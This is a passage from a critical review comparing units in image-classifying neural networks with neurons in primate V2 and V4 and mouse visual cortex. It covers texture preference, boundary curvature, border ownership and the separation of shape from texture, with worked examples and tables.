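The paper's figures allow a rough comparison between these errors and those of simple guesses. The chosen units, with an error of 0.22, explained 60% of the variation between families, so always guessing V2's overall average would give an error of about 0.22 / √0.4, or 0.35. Guessing zero for every family, which assumes no preference, would give about 0.58. A random group from the second layer does no better than guessing the average. Its indices are too large overall, which raises its error, so it ranks the textures better than the error suggests. The best group from the first layer,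 with an error of 0.63, does slightly worse than guessing zero.

Two other search methods gave similar results. One let every unit in the layer have its own weight and reached an error of 0.19. The other discouraged unequal weights, then kept the top 103 units and reached 0.24.

Laskar and colleagues also ran a harder test, choosing the units using 14 families and predicting V2's index for the family left out. The error rose to 0.32, and the rank correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.46. This is still much better than the first layer, and they conclude that the chosen units capture something common to all textures. However, guessing the average of the other 14 families would give an error of about 0.37. Most of the close fit therefore comes from choosing units to fit these 15 families, and we can learn only a little from them about how V2 would respond to a new one.

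Results from the deeper layers also suggest that the search is easy to satisfy:

| AlexNet layer | Average index, no fitting | Rank correlation with V2, random units | Error, chosen units | Rank correlation, chosen units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.89 |

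Without fitting, only the second layer looks much like V2, and units in the third layer prefer noise on average. But when the search selects groups of units to match V2, each of the deeper layers provides a better match than the second, and the fourth provides the best. Laskar and colleagues explain that the indices in the deeper layers range widely enough for a good group to be found. A layer can therefore do well on this test just because its units vary widely, even if a typical unit behaves nothing like a V2 neuron.

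The unfitted figures for the deeper layers also need caution. Texture selectivity increases from V2 to V4, so it is odd that the network's average preference for texture largely disappears after the second layer. This may be a real difference between the network and the brain, or it may be due to the size of the images, which the researchers shrank to 64 pixels across to suit the second layer. Going by AlexNet's filter sizes, a fourth-layer receptive field is about 71 pixels wide, so units in that layer also receive the blank border around the image.

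### Which steps produce the match?

Researchers can measure how well a network matches V2 after each operation within a layer. In AlexNet's second layer, Laskar and colleagues found high errors straight after the convolution, partly because the modulation index is unreliable when responses can be negative. The error fell from 0.33 after rectification to 0.22 after pooling, and the rank correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

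They describe rectification as the main improvement, since the first layer's error was above 0.6. But an error of 0.33 is barely better than guessing V2's average for every family. Rectification seems to give the layer about the right overall preference for texture, while pooling seems to account for most of the agreement about individual textures. That would make sense, because a pooled unit covers a larger area, so it depends less on the exact arrangement of a sample.

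The last operation is local normalization, which divides a unit's response by a quantity that grows with the responses of other units at the same position. It made almost no difference to the fit in the trained network. When Laskar and colleagues retrained AlexNet without normalization, the error rose from 0.22 to 0.30, while the network's classification accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 55.7%. They consider normalization's role mild. The rise to 0.30 isn't small by the yardstick above, but two separately trained networks could differ by chance, so one retrained network isn't enough to establish how much normalization matters to the fit.

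Training has a clearer effect. With random weights in the second layer only, the average index fell from 0.18 to 0.05. With random weights in both layers, it fell to 0.01, and the error for the best 103 units was 0.52. Stacking three or four random layers didn't help. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter, which keeps their values but destroys their spatial pattern, did only slightly better than random weights. Random filters probably do poorly because they aren't tuned to particular spatial frequencies, so they can't pick up correlations between different frequencies or orientations.

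How closely a given layer resembles V2 depends on the network. Laskar and colleagues also tested VGG16, a deeper network with small filters, and measured it after each of its five pooling steps. The error was 0.63 after the first, 0.42 after the second and 0.15 after the third. A unit covers 16 pixels after VGG16's second pooling step and 44 after its third, compared with 39 in AlexNet's second layer. Laskar and colleagues suggest that a unit must cover enough of a texture before it can resemble V2. This is plausible, but the third pooling step also comes after seven convolutions, so the extra processing could be responsible instead. They tried to separate the two explanations by shrinking the images further for VGG16, but the fit became very poor, perhaps because the textures were too blurred.

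### How demanding is the test?

Naturalistic textures contain correlations between the outputs of V1-like filters that the noise images mostly lack. Any model that combines these outputs in a suitable nonlinear way could therefore respond differently to the two kinds of image. Laskar and colleagues note that the Portilla-Simoncelli method itself already amounts to a two-layer model because it measures joint statistics of model V1 neurons, even though it has no explicit V2 neurons.

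Several other models also show the effect:

- Laskar and colleagues cite a paper by Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017), who found stronger responses to texture than to noise in higher layers of deep networks. Their models were AlexNet, VggNet and SHMAX, a hierarchical model based on sparse coding. They linked the effect to sparse firing.
- The sparse-coding model of Bowren and colleagues (2022) came close to human V2's average index at one setting, with the reservations described earlier.
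- *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* (2024) builds V2 receptive fields as linear sums of V1 inputs, using anatomical data on which V1 neurons connect to V2.

These models differ in their wiring and in how they acquire their filters, and only some learn from labelled photographs. The texture preference therefore can't show that V2 develops as a classifier does or computes texture as AlexNet does. The experiments with random weights don't show this either, because they compare training on labels with no training. Laskar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare training on labels with unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from images without labels.

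A unit that passes this test must be sensitive to some structure beyond the mix of spatial frequencies. V1-like filters on their own fail, as do random filters, even several layers deep. But a unit that passes need not be sensitive to the same structure as a V2 neuron, because texture and noise differ in many statistics at once.

The fits also use only population averages. If half of V2's neurons strongly preferred gravel and the other half cloth, the average could be the same as for neurons with a mild preference for both. A group of network units could match that average without any of them responding like an individual V2 neuron. The evidence would be much more convincing if individual units predicted individual V2 neurons' responses to textures that weren't used to choose the units.

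### Do better models of the brain group textures more as people do?

De Paolis and colleagues tested whether networks that resemble the visual system more closely by the usual measures also represent texture in a more human way. They used Brain-Score, a public set of benchmarks that rate how well a network predicts neural responses in V1, V2, V4 and IT, and how closely its object recognition behaviour matches that of primates. They took its ratings for twelve networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, Inception-v3, two VGG networks, three DenseNets and five ResNets.

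As described earlier, they had an algorithm group texture images by their Gram matrices, and measured how much information the groups gave about 47 human classes. They did this at five layers of each network, using mutual information:

I = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here *x* is the human class, *y* is the algorithm's group, and each *p* is a share of the images. With four equally common classes, *I* would be 2 bits if the groups matched the classes perfectly, and 1 bit if the algorithm merged striped with woven and scaly with bumpy.

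The best result was about 2.7 bits out of a possible 5.5, roughly equivalent to sorting the classes without error into six or seven sets of equal size. For most networks, the deepest of the five layers gave the best result, which fits the evidence that texture processing in the cortex continues beyond V2.

The amount of information a network recovered was not significantly correlated with any of its Brain-Score ratings. The correlations were −0.23 for V1, −0.26 for V2, −0.06 for V4, −0.10 for IT and −0.03 for behaviour. De Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms that object-recognition networks don't capture well.

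With only twelve networks, these correlations are very uncertain. For the V2 score, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.73 to 0.37, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship or a modest positive one. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because it treats the five ResNets as independent examples when they share most of their design.

Two of the ResNets also distort the comparison. Ten of the networks have V4 scores between 0.355 and 0.396, but ResNet101 scores 0.062 and ResNet152 scores 0.012, so the correlation for V4 mostly reflects the difference between these two networks and the other ten. The low scores are strange, since the closely related ResNet50 scores 0.395. De Paolis and colleagues don't discuss them, but a technical problem or missing results on the leaderboard seems more likely than the deeper versions being so much worse at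 predicting V4. Repeating the analysis without the two networks would be an easy way to check their effect.

The measure of human perception is open to question too. The classes come from a list of English words for textures, and the dataset includes images for which enough people agreed on a word. A zebra's coat and a striped shirt are both "striped", but few people would mistake one for the other. They also differ in colour, scale and the direction of the stripes, all of which can change a Gram matrix. A network could therefore score lower for separating images that people also see as different.

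It's also unclear what a good score would be. If people sorted the images by appearance, without being told the 47 words, they would probably fall short of 5.5 bits too. The networks' score of 2.7 bits depends on an algorithm that groups images by overall distance, and a classifier trained on the same matrices might recover more.

The finding that networks don't group textures by their English names is fairly solid, but it doesn't establish whether they also differ from people in which textures they treat as similar. Testing that would require asking people directly how similar textures look. De Paolis and colleagues plan large perceptual experiments, though their stated aim is to test the quality of textures synthesized from the networks.

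## Do a network's boundary units resemble neurons in visual cortex?

Some units in AlexNet respond most strongly to the same pieces of outline as neurons in V4 do, and a few in its middle layers also seem to follow the outlines of objects in photographs. Most of the evidence comes from Pospisil and colleagues, who compared single units with single neurons, which the V2 texture studies did not do. But they used simple white shapes, and a unit that scores well on these may not respond to object boundaries in particular.

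### Fitting the curvature model to units and neurons

Pospisil and colleagues showed 362 shapes to AlexNet's 22,096 distinct units. They compared the results with earlier recordings from 109 V4 neurons in awake macaques shown the same shapes. They fitted the APC model of boundary curvature to every unit and neuron. AlexNet was trained only on photographs, but the shapes drove its convolutional layers about as strongly as photographs did. In the fully connected layers, the shapes produced only a third to a half of the response range that photographs did.

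The model's correlation with the responses of a typical V4 neuron was 0.48. It fit typical units from AlexNet's second layer onwards somewhat better, and the fits improved modestly with depth. The best-fitted units and neurons had very similar correlations, though the best neuron's was slightly higher than any unit's.

The noise correction described earlier reverses the order, giving the typical V4 neuron a better fit than the typical unit in every layer. With or without the correction, AlexNet has units across nearly the whole range of fits found in V4.

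The result depends on training. In a network with random weights, about 14% of units had a correlation above 0.5, compared with probably around half in the trained network, judging by its typical scores. None of the random network's units reached the top of the range seen in V4 or the trained network. But a moderate fit is fairly easy to get even without training. A random filter whose positive weights happen to lie at the upper left will tend to prefer shapes that extend in that direction, and the APC model can describe this as a preference for a point at the upper left.

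### Keeping the preference when the shape moves

The V4 neurons that Pospisil and colleagues used to test translation invariance came from a different study, which recorded the responses of 39 neurons to up to 56 shapes at three to five positions. Some of these neurons responded very consistently across positions. In one, responses at the centre of the receptive field correlated at 0.97 with responses a sixth of a receptive field away.

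In AlexNet's second layer, by contrast, the preferred shapes usually changed over distances at which the units still responded strongly. Invariance rose steeply with depth, even relative to receptive field size, but only the fifth convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers had typical scores near or above V4's. Allowing for noise in the neurons didn't change this. Which layer first matches V4 is less certain, because the researchers tested the network with all 362 shapes at steps of two pixels, much more finely than anyone had tested the neurons.

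A convolutional network has to learn translation invariance even though it shares weights across positions. Weight sharing means that when a shape moves, another unit in the same channel responds to it, but it doesn't ensure that the first unit prefers the same shapes at every position. Pooling helps with small shifts, but it doesn't explain the trained network's invariance by itself, because the untrained network had the same pooling and its fully connected units very rarely reached the typical score of the trained ones.

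A small example shows what the weights have to do. Suppose a unit takes input from one channel that responds to points and another that responds to round bulges, each at a left and a right position:

| Weights | Points, left | Bulges, left | Points, right | Bulges, right | Preferred shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same on both sides | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | Pointed at either position |
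| Reversed on the right | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | Pointed on the left, round on the right |

In a preliminary analysis, Pospisil and colleagues found that units with more uniform weights across space tended to be more invariant, though the link weakened in higher layers.

By this logic, a high-low frequency detector should get a low score, since its weights for fine detail are positive on one side and negative on the other. A low score therefore means a unit is unlike these V4 neurons, but the unit may still detect boundaries.

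### What the best-fitting units respond to in photographs

Pospisil and colleagues next looked at the ten units in each layer, from the second onwards, that scored closest to perfect on both fit and invariance. From 50,000 photographs, they found those that most excited and most suppressed each unit, then projected the responses back onto the images.

Unit Conv2-113 shows why this step was needed. Under the APC model, it appeared to prefer a sharp point at the upper left. In photographs, however, it responded most strongly to lines at one orientation and was most suppressed by texture running roughly at right angles to those lines. The APC model fits well because the unit responds to the slanted edges that lead up to the point, which it can do without detecting the point itself.

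Other second-layer units had the same problem. Conv2-108 preferred two lines meeting at the upper left, and it responded as well to the pattern on a bedspread or chair cushion as to an object's edge. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that units in this layer respond to any pattern with the right features, wherever it lies on an object. This is consistent with Conv2-113, whose preferences changed when the shapes moved.

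From the third to the fifth convolutional layers, the preferred patches more often contained part of an object's outline. The table compares some of these units with Conv2-113. TI is the translation-invariance score.

| Unit | APC fit | TI | Preference according to the fit | Photographs that drove it best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conv2-113 | 0.76 | 0.70 | Sharp point at the upper left | Lines at one orientation |
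| Conv3-156 | 0.67 | 0.79 | Moderate bulge, almost anywhere | Lower borders of light objects, especially dogs' paws |
| Conv3-020 | 0.68 | 0.90 | Moderate bulge, almost anywhere | Upper borders of bright forms, such as flames |
| Conv4-203 | 0.71 | 0.77 | Gentle bulge, almost anywhere | Wheels |
| Conv5-161 | 0.72 | 0.85 | Gentle bulge near the top | Rounded tops of white dogs' heads |
| Conv5-144 | 0.65 | 0.89 | Sharp point at the top | Wolves' ears and steeples |

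Choosing units by fit alone would have favored Conv2-113, which has the best fit in this table, over Conv5-144, which has the worst fit but is a much better candidate for a unit that follows object outlines.

The APC model fits for the two third-layer units also add little to the evidence from the photographs. Their angular tuning is 171° wide, the widest the researchers allowed, so the model predicts more than half of the maximum response even when the bulge is on the opposite side of the shape. The photographs suggest a clear preference for lower borders in one unit and upper borders in the other. Conv5-144 is the most convincing single example in the study because the fit and the photographs both show a preference for an upward-facing point.

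Even this example has weaknesses. The researchers judged the photographs by eye, and a wolf's ear has fur as well as a pointed outline. Conv5-161 seemed to use the dogs' eyes as well as the tops of their heads. Photographs also drove the chosen units more strongly than any of the shapes, by about two to one in layers two to four and by more than eight to one in the final layer. Something besides the outline must contribute to these responses, and texture and colour are obvious candidates.

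Pospisil and colleagues recommend the third to fifth convolutional layers as models of V4, which seems right, even though the unit with the best combined score is in a later layer. That unit, FC7-3591, is in the layer just before the class scores, and it responds to starfish and to upright, rabbit-like ears. In the final layer, five of the ten best units were for animals with pointed ears, such as the red wolf and the kit fox, and five were for round things, such as golf balls and bathing caps. It is impressive that a "red wolf" unit responds systematically to plain white shapes, but a unit for one kind of animal is a poor model of V4.

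They also point out that the same doubt applies to the monkey neurons. A V4 neuron that appears to prefer a curve at one position may also prefer the texture or colour of some object that matters to the animal, which experiments with white shapes couldn't reveal.

### Predicting the neurons directly

A network unit and a V4 neuron could both fit the APC model moderately well and still respond differently to many of the shapes. Pospisil and colleagues therefore also tested how well the best single unit predicted each neuron's responses to shapes they had not used to choose the unit, and they tested the APC model the same way. The APC model predicted 56 of the 109 neurons better, and a network unit did so for the other 53. The difference was clear for only 21 neurons, of which the APC model predicted 11 better and a network unit 10.

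The APC model and the best network unit could fit a neuron equally well by capturing the same part of its responses or different parts. To find out which, the researchers removed from each neuron's responses everything that the APC model explained. The best unit's typical correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 between the APC model and the original responses. For most neurons, then, the model and the unit capture much the same part of the response.

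Squaring these correlations shows that the APC model explains about 22% of the variation in a typical neuron's responses and the network unit explains about 8% of the rest, so together they account for less than a third. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but the tie still seems to be between two partial descriptions of V4.

Despite the tie, the network has an advantage because it can also predict responses to photographs, which the APC model can't. The test was also demanding, because it allowed only one unit per neuron. Other researchers predict a neuron's responses from a weighted sum of many units. That would probably work better here too, but it wouldn't show that any single unit behaves like a V4 neuron.

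### Filled shapes and outlines

Pospisil and colleagues used only solid white shapes on black. A unit that responds to a patch of white in the right place could therefore appear to prefer a piece of boundary. Two units in the fourth layer responded more to a large white disc than to any photograph, and the researchers describe them as selective for bright circular regions. They also assume that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark objects.

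Showing a unit the same shapes as solids and as outlines helps to separate its response to the boundary from its response to the fill. A solid shape has a single step in brightness at its border, while an outline has two opposite steps close together and no fill. A unit that responds only to the path of the boundary should prefer the same shapes in both versions.

In *Modeling diverse responses to filled and outline shapes in macaque V4*, Popovkina, Bair and Pasupathy (2019) found that only a minority of V4 neurons responded with similar strength and similar preferences to filled and outline versions of the same shapes. Most responded well to one version and poorly to the other. "Boundary neuron" is therefore too simple a label for many V4 cells, because what lies inside the boundary also affects their responses.

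Most V4 neurons respond differently to solid shapes and outlines. A network unit that responded the same way to both would be a purer boundary detector than those neurons, but a worse model of them. The 2018 comparison included no outlines, so it doesn't show how AlexNet's units would respond to them.

### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

None of these V4 tests involved blur or fine detail, which matter most for high-low frequency detectors. The closest biological parallel so far comes from mouse primary visual cortex. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons whose receptive fields have two parts with different preferences.

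Researchers recorded neurons in awake mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained a digital twin to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the twin to generate one most exciting image, then 20 others that differed from each other as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response to the first. This is feature visualization with a diversity term, applied to a model of a neuron. When they showed the images to the same mice, the varied images produced about 75% of the response to the most exciting one, fairly close to the prediction.

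Many neurons responded best to a fixed pattern in one part of the receptive field and any piece of a particular texture in the other. Ding and colleagues confirmed this in the animals with new images. Images that combined the fixed pattern with varying pieces of texture produced 86% of the response to the earlier varied images, while images made of texture alone produced only 31%. In about 77% of neurons, the texture had finer detail than the fixed pattern.

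The evidence that these neurons detect object boundaries is weaker, because it comes only from the digital twin. Ding and colleagues searched over a million patches of bird photographs in which people had marked the outlines. For 51% of neurons, the patches with the highest predicted responses lined up with the two parts of the receptive field better than random patches did, and for 5% they lined up worse. Bird photographs make such alignment more likely because the bird is often sharp and the background blurred. A neuron that prefers fine detail next to coarse would therefore tend to line up with the bird's outline even if it did not detect boundaries.

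A second test deals with this problem. The researchers kept the birds' outlines but filled the bird and the background with stripes of various widths and orientations. The most exciting patch contained a boundary for 99% of the neurons, compared with at most a quarter of simulated simple and complex cells, the two classic types of V1 neuron. The stripes on the two sides of the preferred boundary differed in these ways:

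| Difference across the boundary | Share of neurons |
| --- | --- |
| Spatial frequency only | 39% |
| Orientation only | 22% |
| Both | 38% |

In this test, the variable part matched the finely striped region and the fixed part matched the coarsely striped one, rather than bird and background as such. The neurons seem to respond to a change in the fineness of detail, which in photographs often coincides with the edge of an object.

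Ding and colleagues note how closely this resembles high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is real, but they compared only descriptions and did not run the same images through a classifier. They also don't discuss that the detectors in InceptionV1 compare texture units on both sides, so they should tolerate rearranged detail on both sides, whereas the mouse neurons need a fixed pattern on one side. A model they tried in which both parts could vary described the neurons less well.

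Ding and colleagues' digital twin is a small convolutional network, so some of its preferences might come from its architecture. The recordings make that unlikely for the two-part structure, which also persisted when the architecture was changed. However, nobody has repeated the boundary tests in live animals. The finding may also not hold in primates. Ding and colleagues say this needs testing because V1 differs in important ways between mice and monkeys.

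### Which side owns the edge?

Many neurons in V2 and V4, and fewer in V1, respond differently to an edge depending on which side the object is on, even when the image inside the receptive field is identical. Researchers call this border ownership. A neuron can detect a change in detail without indicating which side is the object.

The standard test uses a square placed so that one of its sides crosses the receptive field and its other sides fall outside it. Suppose an ordinary edge unit and a border ownership neuron respond as follows:

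| Square and background | Position of the square | Inside the receptive field | Edge unit | Border ownership neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dark on light | Left of the edge | Dark left, light right | 10 | 15 |
| Light on dark | Right of the edge | Dark left, light right | 10 | 5 |
| Light on dark | Left of the edge | Light left, dark right | 0 | 12 |
| Dark on light | Right of the edge | Light left, dark right | 0 | 4 |

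The edge unit's response depends only on the contrast inside its receptive field. The other neuron responds more when the square is on the left, whichever side is darker. The usual score for this preference is the difference between its responses to the square on the left and on the right, divided by their sum. The score is (15 − 5) / (15 + 5) = 0.5 for the first pair of responses and (12 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.5 for the second.

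The preference also holds in natural scenes. *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes* reports that about a quarter of the V2 neurons studied signalled border ownership both for squares and for contours in photographs, and that 94% of these preferred the same side in both.

A feedforward network could produce something similar in principle. Let *e* be 2 when the edge is present and 0 otherwise, and let *c* be +0.5 when the rest of the square is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. A unit that computes

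r = max(0, e + c − 1)

responds with 1.5 to a square on the left and 0.5 to a square on the right. Without the edge it gives 0 in both cases. A researcher who mapped its receptive field with small spots would therefore miss the surrounding area that determines its preference. But the unit must still receive input from that area, so this is easier in deeper layers, where receptive fields are large.

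Yip, Moroze and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching human visual perception through AI-based representation of figure-ground segregation*, trained three feedforward networks (AlexNet, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50) to report which of two overlapping rectangles owned the border between them. The networks learned to do this, even with broken outlines, and relied heavily on junctions, where one rectangle's outline stops at the other's. However, networks trained on outlines did no better than chance on filled rectangles, so they had not learned a general rule about borders. Transfer from filled rectangles to outlines was much better.

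Yip and colleagues trained their networks specifically to determine border ownership, so their results don't show that ordinary classifiers compute it. They also scored each network's final answer, whereas the experiments on neurons measure how a single cell responds to an unchanged edge.

The best single-unit evidence comes from a different kind of network, PredNet, which has feedback connections and learns to predict the next frame of a video. In *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos*, Ye, Wessel and Franken (2025) selected PredNet units whose receptive fields covered one side of a square but none of the others. In three of the network's modules, between 20% and 40% of these units signalled border ownership, compared with the 5% expected by chance. These border-ownership units, like neurons in the brain, kept their preference for a while after the rest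 of the square had disappeared.

When Ye and colleagues retrained the network on sequences of identical frames, the share of ownership units was no longer above chance. This is a slight reason to doubt that training on still photographs is enough to produce them, although reproducing an image is a very different task from naming the object in it. They also describe an earlier feedforward network, trained to separate objects from their background, whose ownership signals changed with the size of the object. Unlike neurons in the brain, its units seemed to rely on differences inside their receptive fields.

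Most explanations of border ownership in the brain involve feedback. The model in *Figure-Ground Organization in Natural Scenes* (Hu, von der Heydt and Niebur, 2019), for example, has cells that combine local features into rough objects and send signals back to the edge cells. *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership* (2019) instead uses signals from cells with large receptive fields in MT, a visual area outside the ventral stream.

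A classifier may not need units that assign individual edges to one side. Zipser, Yu and Olshausen, in *Figure-Ground Organization Emerges in a Deep Net with a Feedback Loop*, argue that feedforward networks recognize objects well without explicitly representing surfaces. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* reports that deeper classifiers are better at selecting the features that belong to the object, which has a similar result to separating the object from the background. A network could select those features by weighting them in its late layers, without any such units.

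Neither Ye and colleagues nor Yip and colleagues ran the square test on the units of an ordinary object classifier, so we don't know whether those units would pass. InceptionV1's best-studied boundary units would probably fail. High-low frequency detectors carry information about ownership, because the sharper side of a boundary in a photograph is usually the object. But unit 345 weights both directions about equally, so it loses most of that information and can indicate a boundary between the wren and the hedge but not which side is the wren.

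## Are texture and boundary shape handled by separate units?

In V4, some neurons specialize in shape or in texture, but many respond to both. Whether units in classifiers specialize is harder to determine, because the usual way of counting "shape" and "texture" dimensions gives the same result for specialized and mixed units. The experiments described so far don't answer this question for V2 or V4 either, since the V2 studies used textures without shapes and Pospisil and colleagues' V4 comparison used shapes without textures.

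### Testing the same V4 neurons with both

Kim, Bair and Pasupathy recorded from 101 neurons in two awake macaques for *Neural Coding for Shape and Texture in Macaque Area V4* (2019). They showed each neuron 225 images of simple outlines, made from 30 of the Pasupathy-Connor shapes, and 21 textures at four orientations and two sizes. They chose textures that varied in coarseness, regularity and directionality, properties people notice when they compare textures.

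Kim and colleagues found 52 neurons whose strongest response to a shape was significantly larger than their strongest response to a texture, and 19 that showed the reverse. They also divided the spread of each neuron's responses to shapes by the spread of its responses to textures. The ratio was above 1.5 in 44 neurons, below about 0.66 in 15, and in between in the other 42. The ratios formed a continuum, but their range was more than five times as wide as expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling each neuron's responses between shapes and textures.

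They then fitted two models to each neuron, the APC model of boundary curvature and a weighted sum of four texture qualities (the three above and contrast). In the table, a model fits a neuron if its correlation with the neuron's responses was above 0.6.

| | Texture model fits | Texture model doesn't fit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APC model fits | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| APC model doesn't fit | 21 | 38 | 59 |
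| Total | 27 | 74 | 101 |

If the two kinds of tuning were unrelated, about 11 neurons (42 × 27 / 101) should fit both models. Only 6 did, so there is some specialization, but the cut-off exaggerates it because a neuron with correlations of 0.61 for shape and 0.59 for texture would count as a shape specialist.

Kim and colleagues also painted ten textures onto three outlines and tested 43 neurons with the 30 combinations. Multiplying a shape value by a texture value predicted the responses well. For example, if a neuron's shape values are 10 for a pointed outline and 4 for a round one, and its texture values are 2 for gravel and 1 for cloth, the four predictions are 20, 10, 8 and 4. The neuron responds more to the pointed outline whichever texture fills it. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.90. The researchers calculated the values from the same 30 responses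 they were predicting, so even random responses would give a correlation of about 0.6, which is still well below 0.90.

This result counts against the idea that V4's shape preferences are just a by-product of sensitivity to texture statistics. Changing the texture inside an outline greatly changes those statistics, yet the neurons mostly kept their preferred outline. The timing also suggests two computations. Responses began to distinguish between shapes about 55 milliseconds after an image appeared, and between textures about 30 milliseconds later. This delay was only about 20 milliseconds in the neurons whose responses varied more with texture.

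Kim and colleagues also give a weaker argument that shape and texture selectivity may have separate mechanisms. They fitted HMax, a model that combines oriented filters, to each neuron's responses to shapes. The fitted model predicted responses to new shapes fairly well (a typical correlation of 0.61) but failed on textures (0.02). However, HMax reached only 0.23 on textures even when fitted to textures, so it may simply be a poor model of texture.

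A brain area can represent shape and texture separately even if each neuron responds to both. For example, one neuron might respond with 10 + *s* + *t* and another with 10 + *s* − *t*, where *s* depends on shape and *t* on texture. Neither response alone reveals the shape, but half their sum is 10 + *s*, and half their difference is *t*. *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex* reports a similar effect for texture and contrast. Decoders could read texture independently of contrast from populations in V2 and V4, but not V1. They did best in V4, where texture selectivity varied most from site to site.

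### Do neurons with similar preferences cluster?

In V1, neurons stacked through the depth of the cortex tend to prefer the same orientation, an arrangement called a column. If V4 processed shape and texture in separate circuits, it might have columns for each. Kim, Namima and colleagues recorded many V4 neurons at once with Neuropixels probes and found sparse clusters for shape and texture but no columns.

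Other studies also find some clustering in V4, but they differ on how V4 compares with V2. *Clustered functional domains for curves and corners in cortical area V4* used single-cell imaging and found that neurons selective for curves or corners cluster together. *Functional clusters for shape, texture, and motion encoding in macaque V2* found fine-scale clusters in V2 and sparser ones in V4. In people, *Mesoscale functional organization and connectivity of color, disparity, and naturalistic texture* found modules for texture in V4 but no clear columns for it in V2. Its brain imaging could have missed smaller modules, so this finding may be compatible with the clusters reported in macaque V2.

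The method can also affect how much clustering appears. *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4* argues for an orderly layout, but a reviewer asked for more detail to help determine whether the technique made clustering inevitable.

*Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex*, a conference abstract, reports two distinct populations in the middle part of IT, one preferring shape and the other animal-like texture. Neurons in the anterior part, further along the ventral stream, prefer combinations of the two, so the separation between shape and texture doesn't increase steadily along the stream.

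### A digital twin of V4

An electrode study can show each neuron only a limited number of images. Bian and colleagues avoided this limit with their digital twin of V4, a convolutional network that predicts responses at 3,048 sites. Besides outlines and flat textures, they used about 30,000 images of solid objects with realistic shading, and flat versions with the same outlines. They scored each site's preference with a solid-flat index:

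SFI = (R_solid − R_flat) / max(R_solid, R_flat)

where each *R* is the site's strongest response to that kind of image. A positive score means a preference for solids. They compared this index with the texture preference index described earlier, and with a site's preference for photographed objects over scrambled versions with similar local texture.

| Preferences compared across sites | Average correlation |
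| --- | --- |
| Texture over shape, and solid over flat (shading only) | −0.59 |
| Texture over shape, and solid over flat (shading and surface texture) | −0.65 |
| Texture over shape, and object over scrambled | −0.42 |
| Solid over flat (shading only), and object over scrambled | 0.14 |
| Solid over flat (shading and surface texture), and object over scrambled | 0.29 |

Sites that preferred outlines therefore tended to prefer solid forms, and sites that preferred texture tended to prefer flat surfaces. Bian and colleagues propose that V4 may encode an object's geometry and its surface appearance in separate, interleaved populations. The first two correlations fit this proposal, but the last two are too low for a single division between geometry and surface to explain all three preferences.

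When the researchers added surface texture to the shading, 787 of the 3,048 sites (25.8%) switched between preferring solid and preferring flat images, though sites with scores near zero can switch after a small change in response. Bian and colleagues say in their discussion that roughly a quarter of sites have the opposite pairing, such as texture with solid form, but 787 is the number of sites that switched, not the number with those pairings.

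Like the earlier indices, this one is unreliable when responses are small. One of Bian and colleagues' example sites had an average index of −0.78 for shaded objects, but its responses to those images ranged only from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.30 to 0.42 for its preferred photographs. Responses of 0.02 to solids and 0.09 to flat images would produce that score. They acknowledge that this test might not establish a real preference for flat surfaces at that site.

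The twin's results also call for caution because it learned from calcium signals, an indirect measure of neural activity, recorded while three macaques viewed photographs. Each site averages about 100 neurons, so a site with 50 shape specialists and 50 texture specialists could look the same as one with 100 mixed neurons. The training also encouraged neighbouring sites to respond similarly, so the 3,048 sites are not independent pieces of evidence, and clusters could look smoother than they are.

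Simple outlines and computer-generated solids look very different from the photographs used to train the twin, so its predictions for them could be wrong. Bian and colleagues report that the twin's responses varied more across textures than across shapes, but Kim and colleagues found the opposite in real V4 neurons. The difference might come from the larger set of textures, from averaging many neurons, or from the twin being too sensitive to texture. Ding and colleagues checked their mouse twin by showing its preferred images to the same animals, and the V4 predictions need a similar test.

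### From photographs to scrambled textures

*Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images* (Lieber et al., 2025), a conference abstract, reports V4 recordings made with images closer to everyday scenes. The researchers scrambled photographs using the Portilla-Simoncelli method, which preserves local texture statistics. They matched these statistics within smaller or larger regions to make images ranging from lightly to fully scrambled.

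V4 neurons responded about equally strongly to photographs and scrambled images, but their population responses distinguished two photographs 50% better than two scrambled images. V4 must therefore be sensitive to some structure that the scrambling removed. This sensitivity was fragile, because light scrambling changed the responses almost as much as full scrambling did.

*Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* seems to suggest the opposite. It found that responses to intact images in both V1 and V4 were strongly correlated with responses to "texforms", synthetic versions that keep an object's texture and rough form but are hard to recognize. But texforms preserve more of the layout than full scrambling does, and two sets of responses can be strongly correlated and still differ enough for a decoder to separate them.

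*Responses of neurons in macaque V4 to object and texture images*, a preprint on the same kind of experiment, reports that the difference between responses to photographs and to scrambled images grew slowly and peaked 190 milliseconds after the response began. This is consistent with the early shape selectivity that Kim and colleagues found, because they measured when neurons first distinguished between isolated outlines, which is probably easier than detecting the structure of a whole photograph.

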